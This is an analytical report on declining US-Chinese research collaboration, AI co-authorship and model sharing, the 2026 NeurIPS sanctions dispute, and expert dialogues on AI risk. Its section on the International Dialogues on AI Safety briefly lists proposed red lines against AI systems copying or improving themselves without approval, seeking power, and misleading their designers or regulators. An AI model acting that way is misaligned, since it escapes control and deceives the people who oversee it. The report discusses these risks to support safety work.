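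While pursuing self-reliance, China is still trying to attract people and knowledge from abroad, but it is controlling more of what leaves. In 2020 the science ministry told evaluators that at least a third of the papers a researcher submits for assessment should come from Chinese journals, which made publishing abroad with an American partner somewhat less valuable. In October 2025 China created a visa that young foreign science and technology graduates can get without a job offer.

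## How far joint publication has fallen, and why

Both governments have given researchers reasons not to collaborate, and joint publication has weakened. Estimates of the decline differ widely. One puts it at about a fifth, another puts collaboration close to its 2005 level, and US government tables imply about as many joint papers in 2024 as in 2018. Much of the disagreement comes from using different counts and denominators.

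### Number, share and intensity

The number of joint papers is the easiest measure to understand, but it tends to rise whenever either country publishes more.

Share corrects for this by dividing the joint papers by one country's total, so each country has its own figure. Many reports instead divide by a country's international papers, meaning those with any foreign co-author. A fall in that figure means that other foreign partners account for more of the country's international papers, not that its researchers are doing more of their work at home.

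As a formula, collaboration intensity is:

I = C / √(R_A × R_B)

Here C is the number of joint papers, and R_A and R_B are the total papers from countries A and B. Dividing by the geometric mean keeps the larger country from dominating the measure. If one country publishes 100 papers and the other 10,000, the ordinary average is 5,050 but the geometric mean is 1,000.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that A's output grows by a quarter over ten years and B's grows fivefold:

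| Invented figures | First year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| A's papers | 100 | 125 |
| B's papers | 100 | 500 |
| Joint papers | 20 | 24 |
| Joint papers as a share of A's | 20% | 19.2% |
| Joint papers as a share of B's | 20% | 4.8% |
| Intensity | 0.20 | 0.096 |

Joint papers have risen by a fifth, but intensity has more than halved because B's scientists wrote most of their extra papers with one another. Intensity can fall in this way even if no partnership ends.

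### Checking the totals

Simon and Wagner write that joint papers fell by nearly 20 percent, from a peak of about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022, and they credit the figures to the US National Science Foundation. The foundation's own tables do not support the 2022 figure. Its statistics office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), uses Scopus, a database of publications owned by the publisher Elsevier. NCSES's *Publications Output* reports 241,823 American papers with a foreign co-author in 2022, of which 24.2 percent, or about 58,500, had a Chinese co-author.

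The higher number is close to a count for the following year. The National Science Board's *Internationally coauthored S&E publications, by selected region, country, or economy pairs* (2020) lists 55,382 joint papers in 2018, up from 2,122 in 1996.

The same method gives estimates for other years. NCSES counted 239,344 American papers with international co-authors in 2020, and its *Discovery* (2026) gives nearly 240,000 for 2024, 23 percent of them with a Chinese co-author. *Discovery* also gives both countries' total output, so the intensity of collaboration can be calculated.

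| Year | Joint papers | China's share of American international papers | American output | Chinese output | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 55,400 | 25.7% | 441,000 | 513,000 | 0.116 |
| 2020 | about 63,000 | 26.3% | 454,000 | 673,000 | 0.114 |
| 2022 | about 58,500 | 24.2% | 449,000 | 892,000 | 0.092 |
| 2024 | about 55,000 | 23% | 440,000 | 1,079,000 | 0.080 |

The intensity figures are approximate because they mix editions of the tables, and the database changes a little between editions. The output columns also divide each paper among its authors' countries, while the joint-paper figures count each paper in full. The intensity figures are therefore better for comparing years than for comparing with other studies.

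On this evidence, the number of joint papers kept rising until about 2020. It then fell by around 18 percent to roughly 52,000 in 2023, according to the National Science Board (2025), and recovered slightly in 2024. Simon and Wagner's figure of "nearly 20 percent" is about right for the drop from the peak, but the drop came later than they say and from a higher starting point. By the same count, the roughly 5,700 joint papers that House Select Committee staff traced to Pentagon and Energy Department money over two years were about 5 percent of the total.

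The number of joint papers was almost the same in 2018 and 2024, but intensity fell by about 31 percent because China's output more than doubled while American output hardly changed. About 10 percent of American papers had a Chinese co-author in both 2018 and 2022. Over the same period, the share of Chinese papers with an American co-author fell from just under 10 percent to 6 percent.

Other counts put the peak in other years. Simon and Wagner also use Clarivate's Web of Science database and find that joint papers fell by nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2024. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Recent Trends in China's Collaborative Research with Developed Countries* (March 2026) uses the same database but shows no fall before 2021. Its figures, which appear to be yearly averages, rise from 55,279 joint papers in 2017–2019 to 56,159 in 2019–2021. Over the same period, the share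 of China's international papers with American co-authors fell from 44.5 to 39.2 percent. The report's data on papers stop at 2022. An Elsevier study that Holly Chik described in the *South China Morning Post* found that joint output grew from 2017 and dipped slightly in 2021.

Some of this variation comes from what each database covers and how analysts clean the data. NCSES's quality filters, for example, removed about 7 percent of Chinese papers published between 2008 and 2023, according to its *Technical Appendix*. The peak could reasonably be dated to any year from 2017 to 2020. Since then the number of joint papers has probably fallen by an eighth to a fifth.

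### Critical technologies

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports a much steeper decline in a narrower part of science. It covers more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies that the institute considers critical. Joint work in these fields peaked in 2019. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter. The United States is still China's largest partner, but the intensity of the partnership has fallen nearly to its 2005 level.

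ASPI gives more weight to joint papers with smaller teams because it considers a smaller team a more direct collaboration. For example, a paper by one American and one Chinese author counts for more than a paper that also has three German authors. The weighted total replaces C in the intensity formula.

Across science as a whole, collaboration is still more intense than it was around 2005. In 2004 only 7 percent of American international papers had a Chinese co-author. A rough calculation from the NCSES tables puts intensity that year at about 0.03, less than half the 2024 figure of 0.08. Part of the gap between this result and ASPI's may come from weighting, since ASPI gives each pair of countries less credit for papers with authors from several countries, and such papers have become more common. But the gap is large enough to suggest that collaboration has weakened more in the technologies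 governments worry about than in science generally.

ASPI concludes that research security policies "are having an effect". Its main evidence is that the downturn began soon after the China Initiative. The article's figures for Britain fit this conclusion less well. The national grants agency, UK Research and Innovation, cut its funding for joint projects with China from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, yet the intensity of British collaboration with China levelled off instead of falling. Researchers evidently found other funding, at least for a while.

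### Did sensitive fields lose the most?

Simon and Wagner think the decline was selective, a deliberate narrowing of collaboration in strategically sensitive areas. They found that over ten years, joint American and Chinese papers on advanced neural network applications fell by 53.64 percent, and those on advanced wireless communication by almost as much. Joint papers on the genetics of disease rose by 77.78 percent, on liver disease by 55.56 percent and on seismic imaging by 41.89 percent.

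Six months later Wagner (2026), one of the same authors, appeared to find the reverse in *The Securitization of Science*. The share of Chinese papers with any foreign co-author fell in every field after 2018, but it fell least in fields with obvious military uses. It fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in computing, engineering, materials science and physics, and by 8 to 24 in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other health professions. Wagner concludes that governments made collaboration harder without suppressing it in sensitive fields.

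The two results can both be true because Wagner counts partners from all countries. If a computing laboratory in Hefei writes a paper with a group in Singapore instead of one in Illinois, Simon and Wagner's count falls by one and Wagner's share stays the same. The Japanese agency's figures show that Chinese researchers were widening their choice of partners. Between 2013–2017 and 2018–2022, China's joint papers with the United States grew 1.6 times, while those with Britain grew 2.3 times and those with Australia 2.2 times. China's international papers in computer science more than doubled.

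Wagner allows that some researchers changed partners, which matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests. American rules are meant to limit American ties, so if Chinese computer scientists replaced their American partners with British ones, the rules worked as intended, at least in the United States. Wagner's data are not enough to establish whether this happened.

The pattern in health research also predates the security measures. The Japanese agency found that between 2009–2011 and 2019–2021, the share of Chinese papers with foreign coauthors fell from 27.8 to 19 percent in clinical medicine but rose from 27.7 to 32.8 percent in computing and mathematics. Chinese hospitals were publishing far more work of their own, which is a better explanation for the decline in nursing and dentistry than the Justice Department's actions.

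Neither study establishes how much sensitive work has stopped. Simon and Wagner's topics are narrow, and some may include few papers. Rises of 77.78 and 55.56 percent are seven ninths and five ninths, which would be unlikely if the counts ran into the thousands. The shrinking topics also include water treatment and urban transport, which few people would call sensitive. Simon and Wagner point out that several of the shrinking topics match the priorities of Made in China 2025, so Chinese researchers may have been following their own government's guidance.

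Authors may also have started to describe the same work differently. Wagner compared the words in the titles and abstracts of computer science papers sampled from 2014–2017 and 2019–2023. "Jamming" became about half as common in papers with Chinese authors but nearly five times as common worldwide. "Agriculture" became almost 17 times as common in the Chinese papers and about four times as common worldwide. If authors were avoiding military-sounding words, a database that sorts papers partly by their wording could show a topic shrinking while the work continued. But "drone" became about seven times as common in the Chinese papers, which is hard to reconcile with a general effort to sound harmless. The samples had only 4,000 and 5,000 Chinese papers, and Wagner calls the results preliminary.

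The two countries still did a great deal of joint research in sensitive subjects well after 2018. Clarivate (2023) found that more than a quarter of American papers on automation control and on telecommunications had a Chinese co-author. The National Science Board counted 25,530 semiconductor papers that American and Chinese researchers published together between 2002 and 2023. The next most productive pair, the United States and South Korea, had 9,605.

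### What China's growth explains

China's own growth accounts for much of the fall in share and intensity. By Wagner's counts, Chinese output rose from about 604,000 papers in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025, an increase of 117 percent, although the paper gives it as 54 percent. Papers with no foreign co-author rose from 464,000 to 1.08 million. International papers also increased, from about 140,000 to 230,000, but their share of Chinese output fell.

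Chinese scientists' domestic work was also getting better, or at least other scientists were citing it more. In 2018 purely Chinese papers received about 15 percent fewer citations than the world average for their field and year. By 2025 they received about the average. Papers with foreign co-authors were still cited considerably more, so Chinese scientists still had reason to look for partners abroad, but they had more good colleagues to choose from at home.

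In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the relative decline began before Washington's restrictions. They analysed 39.35 million papers from 2000 to 2022 with a statistical model that allows for the distance between cities and how much each city publishes. After adjusting for those factors, they found that American and Chinese researchers were not especially likely to work together, and became less likely to do so from 2015. That was three years before the China Initiative, and the number of joint papers was still rising. The Initiative's prosecutions therefore cannot have started the relative decline, though they may well have added to it.

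China's partnership with the United States shrank more than its others, though growth at home should have diluted them all to a similar degree. Springer Nature's Chinese office examined papers from 2013 to 2023 in a study reported in Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research*. The international share of Chinese papers peaked at 26.6 percent in 2018 and had fallen by about 7 percentage points by 2023. The share with an American co-author fell by 6.4 points from its 2017 peak, the largest drop for any country in the study. Most other partners roughly kept pace with China's growth.

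NCSES publishes an index that helps separate the causes because it excludes domestic papers. It divides China's share of American international papers by China's share of the world's international papers. A value of 1 means that Americans work with Chinese colleagues as often as China's weight in international science would predict. The index was 0.84 in 2003 and 1.00 in 2022. Applying the same formula to the National Science Board's counts for 2018 gives 1.17.

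American researchers therefore went from working with China somewhat more than expected to working with it exactly as much as expected. Had the 2018 ratio held, there would have been about 68,000 joint papers in 2022, nearly 10,000 more than there were. This rough estimate is probably the best available measure of the loss specific to these two countries in that year. Neither China's domestic growth nor the general tendency of other countries to rely less on American partners can explain the loss, because the index takes both into account.

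The index still does not account for falling American output in some fields. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of American papers fell by 35 percent in physics and 26 percent in materials science, while it rose in health and the social sciences, according to NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field*. Physics and materials science are among the fields in which China publishes most with foreign colleagues. With Americans publishing less in these fields, Chinese researchers would have found fewer American co-authors even if relations between the two countries had been better.

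### The pandemic and the two governments

The decline began around 2020, when COVID-19 stopped most visits between the two countries. The international share of papers slipped in every major country except Britain, and the Japanese agency attributes that general dip mainly to the pandemic. It thinks the sharper fall in China's work with the United States also reflects political friction.

That judgement looks right. According to Simon and Wagner, American papers with European Union co-authors grew by 21 percent between 2017 and 2024, and papers with Indian co-authors nearly doubled. The pandemic could still have hurt ties with China more than ties with Europe, because China kept its border closed for so long, and the small recovery in joint papers in 2024 may be a sign of this. But the closure affected all of China's foreign partners, and the partnership with the United States suffered most.

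The policies of the two governments are therefore the most likely cause of much of the remaining loss. The best evidence for the effect of American policy comes from studies of individual scientists, which found that those with Chinese partners fell behind similar colleagues after the 2018 investigations. National totals are less useful because papers take time to publish, so the effects of measures taken in 2018 should have begun to appear around 2020, when the pandemic arrived.

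The effect of Chinese policy is harder to assess. The Data Security Law of 2021 and the broader espionage law of 2023 came too late to have started the decline, although they may have deepened it. Joint papers on the genetics of disease grew faster than those on any other topic Simon and Wagner list, despite the stricter 2019 rules on genetic material. Officials may have approved most projects, or many of the papers may have used samples collected years earlier. The 2020 instruction to give more weight to Chinese journals came at about the right time, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on joint work.

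Simon and Wagner report that many researchers in China now see an American partner as a risk to their careers, and some avoid such partnerships without any official telling them to. It is hard to say which government caused these decisions, because American investigations made Chinese scientists wary, and so did the prospect of having to explain foreign contacts to their own authorities.

### Changed addresses and delayed papers

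Some of the lost joint papers may still be published but no longer counted as joint. The counts go by address, so a scientist with posts in both Tennessee and Beijing could produce a joint paper alone. After federal investigators began searching publications for undeclared Chinese posts, such scientists had good reason to give up the second post or at least stop listing it. An analysis of Scopus data for the journal Nature found that the number of researchers with both American and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20 percent between 2019 and 2021.

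A scientist who stops listing a Beijing address can lower the count of joint papers. Collaboration has declined if the scientist resigned from the post there, but not if the same two laboratories still exchange students and data. Nobody has published an estimate of how many papers left the count this way. An analyst could make one by removing every paper whose only link between the countries is a single author with two addresses, and checking how much of the decline since 2020 remains.

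Migration can raise or lower the count of joint papers. When a Chinese-born professor leaves Princeton for Shenzhen, new papers with former American colleagues count as joint, even though the same people are working together. Papers with colleagues in Shenzhen, which would once have counted as joint, now count as purely Chinese. A wave of returning scientists could therefore raise the number of joint papers for a few years and lower it later, as ties to former colleagues weaken.

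The figures are also out of date when they are published. The American totals and ASPI's series stop at 2024, before the National Science Foundation's ban on work with listed institutions, the Pentagon's expanded list and China's draft controls on AI technology. Simon and Wagner expect a much larger decline. Wagner adds that the record cannot show partnerships that fear prevented from forming. A Chinese student whom the 2020 visa ban kept out of an American doctoral programme might otherwise have published a first paper with an American professor in 2022 or 2023, and the two might have kept writing together for decades.

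## Joint AI research and shared models, 2000 to 2026

AI is now among the most politically sensitive subjects the two countries study together, and their researchers began drifting apart before the recent disputes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 1.4 million Web of Science publications to divide international AI research into four phases. Western countries dominated the network of joint papers from 2000 to 2009. China became a second centre between 2010 and 2016, and collaboration peaked from 2017 to 2021, despite worsening political relations. Since 2022 the network has been in what the researchers call "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang told The Wire China that one cluster is forming around China and another around the United States, and that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019.

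Raw counts hide an older trend. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined nearly two million AI papers. For each year they built random networks in which every country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and joint papers. They then compared the actual number of US-Chinese papers with the number in the random networks:

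z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

From 2000 to 2021, researchers in the United States and China wrote more and more AI papers together, but z, a relative measure of their collaboration, was negative and kept falling. The relative decline in AI, as in science generally, therefore began before the China Initiative.

The size of the gap is harder to judge, because z-scores tend to grow with the counts. If the expected count under the model is 100 joint papers, give or take 10, and the actual count is 90, the z-score is −1. If the expected count is 10,000, give or take 100, and the actual count is 9,000, the z-score is −10, although the shortfall is 10 percent both times. Gallo and colleagues found the same trend with two other random models, so its direction is fairly reliable, but they do not estimate how many papers are missing.

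According to Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, China is the main foreign partner of American, British and European Union AI researchers. This is largely because China publishes so many AI papers. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China's share of the world's AI papers rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 percent to under 25 percent. With that much output, China can be the largest foreign partner of American researchers and still work with them less than its size would predict.

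### Whether collaboration makes the papers better

The harm from this drift depends partly on how good the joint papers are. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024), in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, studied 5.4 million AI papers and about 363,000 scientists from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually runs the laboratory, and called it joint if a co-author worked in the other country. They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received within two years.

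Joint papers tend to have more authors, and the Chinese-led ones come more often from leading institutions, so a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of collaboration. AlShebli and colleagues therefore matched each joint paper to others from the same year with the same team size and last-author institution. Chinese-led papers with an American co-author received more citations throughout the period. American-led papers with a Chinese co-author had no citation advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years.

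This could mean that collaboration improves research, or that stronger researchers attract foreign partners more easily. Matching by institution does not settle the question, since a university can have one excellent AI laboratory and one mediocre one. The team's strongest test compared joint papers with other papers by the same last author. The advantage remained, so better laboratory heads cannot be the whole explanation. But a professor may save the most promising project for an overseas partner, or the partner may be an exceptional scientist who would have improved any paper.

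Joint papers might also collect more citations because people in two countries know the authors. To test this, the team ignored citations from the last author's own country and found broadly the same result. That removes only half of the problem, because an American-led paper could still gain readers through its Chinese co-author. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences, which is more convincing evidence because reviewers there do not see the authors' names.

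A better test would examine researchers whom politics has cut off from their partners. Aghion and colleagues' study of Chinese scientists after 2018 came close. It was not specific to AI, but it found a relative fall in research quality among those who had worked with Americans, which suggests that collaboration itself accounts for part of the advantage.

AlShebli and colleagues also compared partner countries and found that American collaborations were cited most when the partner was China, but Chinese collaborations were cited more with partners in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada than with Americans. They suggest that the United States may therefore have more to lose from a separation. The comparison was exploratory, and their data stop before large language models transformed the field.

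### Joint papers at NeurIPS

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, published in January 2026, examined papers from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important meetings in AI. In 2025, 141 of the 5,290 papers (2.7 percent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) in 2024.

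"Steady" is a fair description of these figures. The number of joint papers rose by seven while their share fell by 0.3 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance. But both conferences took place well after the peak that Zhang found in 2019, so the partnership may have steadied at a lower level.

The number of joint papers was also small. Tsinghua University alone appeared on 390 papers in 2025, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, nearly three times as many as all the joint papers. Mengye Ren of New York University, the conference's communications chair that year, told The Wire China that, from his personal observation, there had been "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries.

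The percentage understates the joint papers' share of American and Chinese work, because the total also includes papers from Canada, Germany and other countries. If American institutions had contributed to a hypothetical 2,000 of the papers, the 141 joint ones would be 7 percent of the American total. Will Knight, who wrote the article, used an AI coding model to search for the names of institutions and checked as many results as possible by hand, so the count may have missed some papers.

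### Using each other's models

Researchers can also build on each other's work without meeting. Knight found that Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta, played an important part in 106 of the 2025 papers with authors at Chinese institutions. Qwen, from Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with authors at American institutions.

Anyone can download the files that make up an open-weight model. A laboratory in Beijing can take Llama, train it further on medical records, and test whether its diagnoses improve. It can also alter the model's internal calculations and see how the answers change. Neither the Beijing team nor most universities could afford to train such a model from scratch. A closed model is much less useful for this kind of research because outsiders can send it questions but not examine its parameters.

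American companies use Chinese models for the same reason. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen, which was fast and cheap. In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, an American programming tool, acknowledged that it had built its new coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot.

Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told WIRED that the two countries' AI ecosystems are "inextricably enmeshed", though this is more true of their tools than of their people. Meta does not need to know who has downloaded Llama, and users cannot ask its engineers why they chose one training method over another. Companies that publish a model's parameters often withhold its training data and their failed experiments. Sharing models in this way does not train students or help researchers learn whether they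 can trust a foreign colleague.

Politics interrupts model sharing less easily than joint projects. Sharing a model requires no visa and usually no licence, and China's draft export controls of October 2026 would exempt parameters that are already public. American companies have shut Chinese users out of closed models, but Meta cannot take back copies of Llama already downloaded in China. Meta and Alibaba could, however, stop publishing new versions of their models.

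### Chinese AI researchers in the United States

Many of the remaining personal ties depend on people who have moved between the two countries. AlShebli and colleagues found that the United States was the largest source of AI scientists moving to China, and China the largest source of those moving to the United States. At least 96 percent of those moving in each direction were of Asian descent, judging by their names.

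| Scientists compared | Papers with a co-author in the other country |
|---|---|
| In China, moved from the United States | 54% |
| In China, similar but did not move from the United States | 3% |
| In the United States, moved from China | 42% |
| In the United States, similar but did not move from China | 1.5% |

For scientists who moved from the United States to China, the share of papers with an American co-author fell from 57 percent just after the move to about 36 percent a decade later. For those who moved from China to the United States, the share with a Chinese co-author rose slightly, from 45 to 51 percent. Scientists who settle in the United States therefore seem to keep collaborating across the two countries for longer than those who return to China.

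These figures leave out anyone who moved before publishing a first paper, as many students do. KrASIA cites a study by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, that includes more of them. It found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. This differs slightly from counting people born in China, but few foreigners take their first degree there.

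Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, 10 had returned to China and 3 had gone elsewhere. The share who stayed is close to that of Chinese doctoral graduates in the 2000s, even though these researchers had lived through the prosecutions, the pandemic and the new visa rules.

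Sheehan estimates that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and finds it hard to imagine that anything stolen could match that contribution. Nobody has measured the thefts, and a single important secret could matter more than many papers. But the estimate does show roughly how much research the United States would put at risk by making these researchers unwelcome.

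The researchers in Sheehan's group already had positions in America in 2019, so the fact that they stayed is weak evidence of where students are choosing to go now. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Jobs in China have also improved. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went home to found Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. ByteDance, Ant Group and other Chinese companies had recruiting booths at NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025. One Chinese student at Princeton considering a job at ByteDance said it was possible to work at the frontier of AI in China too.

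### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published that year's conference handbook. It said that the foundation running the conference could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury's sanctions office for identifying those organisations.

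That link caused most of the trouble. The tool covers the SDN list, which names people and organisations with whom Americans may generally not deal. It also covers companies under much narrower restrictions, and the handbook, read literally, excluded them too. For example, the Treasury had barred Americans from buying shares in Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and the chipmaker SMIC, but that ban did not stop Americans from reviewing papers by the companies' engineers.

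On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, the main professional body for Chinese computer scientists, opposed the rule and asked researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reported a similar appeal by the Chinese Association of Automation. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help run the review process. On Thursday Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed organisation, also refused to review, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

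The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, joined the boycott on Friday 27 March. It accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). CAST said in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop paying for scholars to attend and would spend the money on Chinese conferences, or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. It also said it would not count papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 as representative achievements in applications for its project funding.

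NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters. It changed the link and said that the restriction applied only to the SDN list, as in the past. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and wrote that "the responsibility for that error is ours". The explanation is believable because no law required the wider ban and the organisers had little to gain from it. The boycott probably sped up the correction, because by one count China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers at the 2025 conference, and NeurIPS could hardly replace those authors and reviewers.

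NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page still has the narrower rule, which bars submissions from anyone who is on the SDN list or whom the organisers reasonably believe to be affiliated with someone on it. The page also wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, which suggests that it was not checked very carefully. The law may be less strict than the page implies. In 2004 the same office decided that American journals could review and copyedit papers from countries under embargo, including Iran and Cuba. That decision concerned countries rather than named organisations, so the conference's lawyers still had some reason for caution.

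CAST kept its boycott after the apology. Its statement excluded NeurIPS papers only from applications for CAST's own projects and did not stop other Chinese societies from recognising them, although The Wire China described it more broadly as a refusal to count the papers when assessing CAST's scientists' work. Universities make their own decisions about promotion. The informal effect may have been larger. One former NeurIPS area chair, a senior volunteer who oversees reviewers, said many colleagues would not submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" in China. National bodies also began asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make them more competitive.

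### The same mistake in 2019

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had imposed a similar restriction in 2019, when it barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers. Reviewers read manuscripts before publication, and the IEEE feared that showing one to a Huawei engineer might count as exporting technology to a company on the Entity List. Huawei's staff could still submit their own papers, whereas the 2026 handbook would have excluded authors.

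The IEEE and NeurIPS, both American organisations, each read the law too broadly and lifted the resulting restrictions within days, after Chinese scientists protested. In 2019, the China Computer Federation suspended its ties with the IEEE's communications society, and a Peking University professor resigned from two IEEE editorial boards. The IEEE reversed its decision after hearing from the Commerce Department, while NeurIPS corrected its own reading of the rules.

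The Chinese response in 2026 also went further because CAST used research funding to steer scientists away from NeurIPS and kept the policy after the conference backed down. Chinese researchers had now seen two of the field's main institutions exclude colleagues by mistake. The second episode gave advocates of strong Chinese conferences a much better argument than government slogans did.

### Chinese participation in December 2026

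The boycott's effect on the conference is not yet clear. NeurIPS opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December, and no count of its papers by country seems to have appeared. Not all Chinese scientists have withdrawn. The organising committee includes people from Peking University and Ant Group. Liu Tie-Yan, who used to work at Microsoft Research Asia, is to give an invited talk, the first by someone from a university or research institute in mainland China, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026).

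The China Computer Federation had downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence from A to B in a ranking that Chinese universities use for promotions. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers to its August 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60 percent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. This suggests that official disapproval does not deter everyone, although the number might have been higher without the downgrade, and a downgrade is milder than a boycott.

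Far fewer Chinese researchers reached Bremen than the 669 who had registered. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, said that German consular officers in Guangzhou had refused visas to many of them. Chinese scientists do not need an American visa for a conference held outside the United States, but those going to Sydney still need an Australian one.

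## Talks on AI risk between experts and governments, 2019 to December 2026

While joint research on AI was declining, a small number of American and Chinese experts began meeting to discuss the technology's risks. Most of these meetings were Track II dialogues, in which experts and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. The two governments held one formal session in 2024 and agreed to a continuing dialogue only in September 2026. Nearly all of these talks have aimed at coordination, in which each country pursues a shared aim separately, rather than collaboration, in which people from both countries do the work together.

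### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

In October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began one of the longest-running dialogues, on AI and national security. They have held twelve rounds. John Allen, a retired Marine general who then ran Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds. In December 2020 they wrote in the magazine Noema that the participants had discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how much human oversight such weapons need.

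The participants also found that they were using the same words differently. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese expert who proposes a discussion of AI *anquan* might be thinking of a model that behaves unpredictably or of one that a foreign power has hacked, and an English translator has to choose between the two meanings. The two institutions therefore produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Shared definitions matter because a warning about an AI "incident" is of little use if the recipient understands the word differently.

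AI companies held separate talks. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to two confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The companies know much more than governments do about how their models fail, but they compete with Chinese companies, which limits what they will say.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

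The best-known expert meetings on extreme risks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four senior computer scientists convened the first, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Hongjiang Zhang, who had worked with Ya-Qin Zhang at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, took part in the second meeting. People who had worked in both countries during the partnership years therefore made these dialogues easier to organise.

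Each of the first four meetings ended with a public statement.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of the most capable models; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five "red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between governments on preparing for AI emergencies; evidence of safety from developers of highly capable models; international funds for safety research |
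| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers before they deploy a model; red lines that other countries can verify; more research on systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing statement was the most specific, and set five red lines. It said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. It also said that no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Under the fifth red line, no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four.

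Governments have taken up little of this directly. Neither the United States nor China adopted the spending target. China did require companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, but that system predated the first statement and dealt largely with content. The red lines had a closer counterpart in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 AI companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. One was Zhipu AI of Beijing, whose chief executive had signed the red lines two months before. But the promise was voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds.

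The emergency preparations requested in Venice resemble the incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up in 2026. This does not prove that the dialogues influenced the agreement, since governments routinely set up hotlines to manage the risk of a crisis. But the Chinese participants had access to senior leaders. Xi Jinping praised Yao's work at Tsinghua in a public letter in June 2024, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The dialogues probably helped most by giving officials in both countries respected experts from their own country who took the risks seriously.

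### Summits, reports and a Chinese association

Britain invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, appeared on stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China did not join a smaller group that agreed on the second day to support government testing of new models.

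Later summits did not bring the two countries closer. China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, but the United States refused to.

Scientific reports have been a steadier link. The governments at the Bletchley summit asked Bengio to lead an international report on the risks of advanced AI, much as climate scientists assess their field for governments. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were among the senior advisers on the first full edition, published in January 2025. TIME reported that China backed the second edition in February 2026 and the United States did not. Agreeing on a report does not commit governments to a policy, but it gives officials a common description of the evidence, including where experts disagree.

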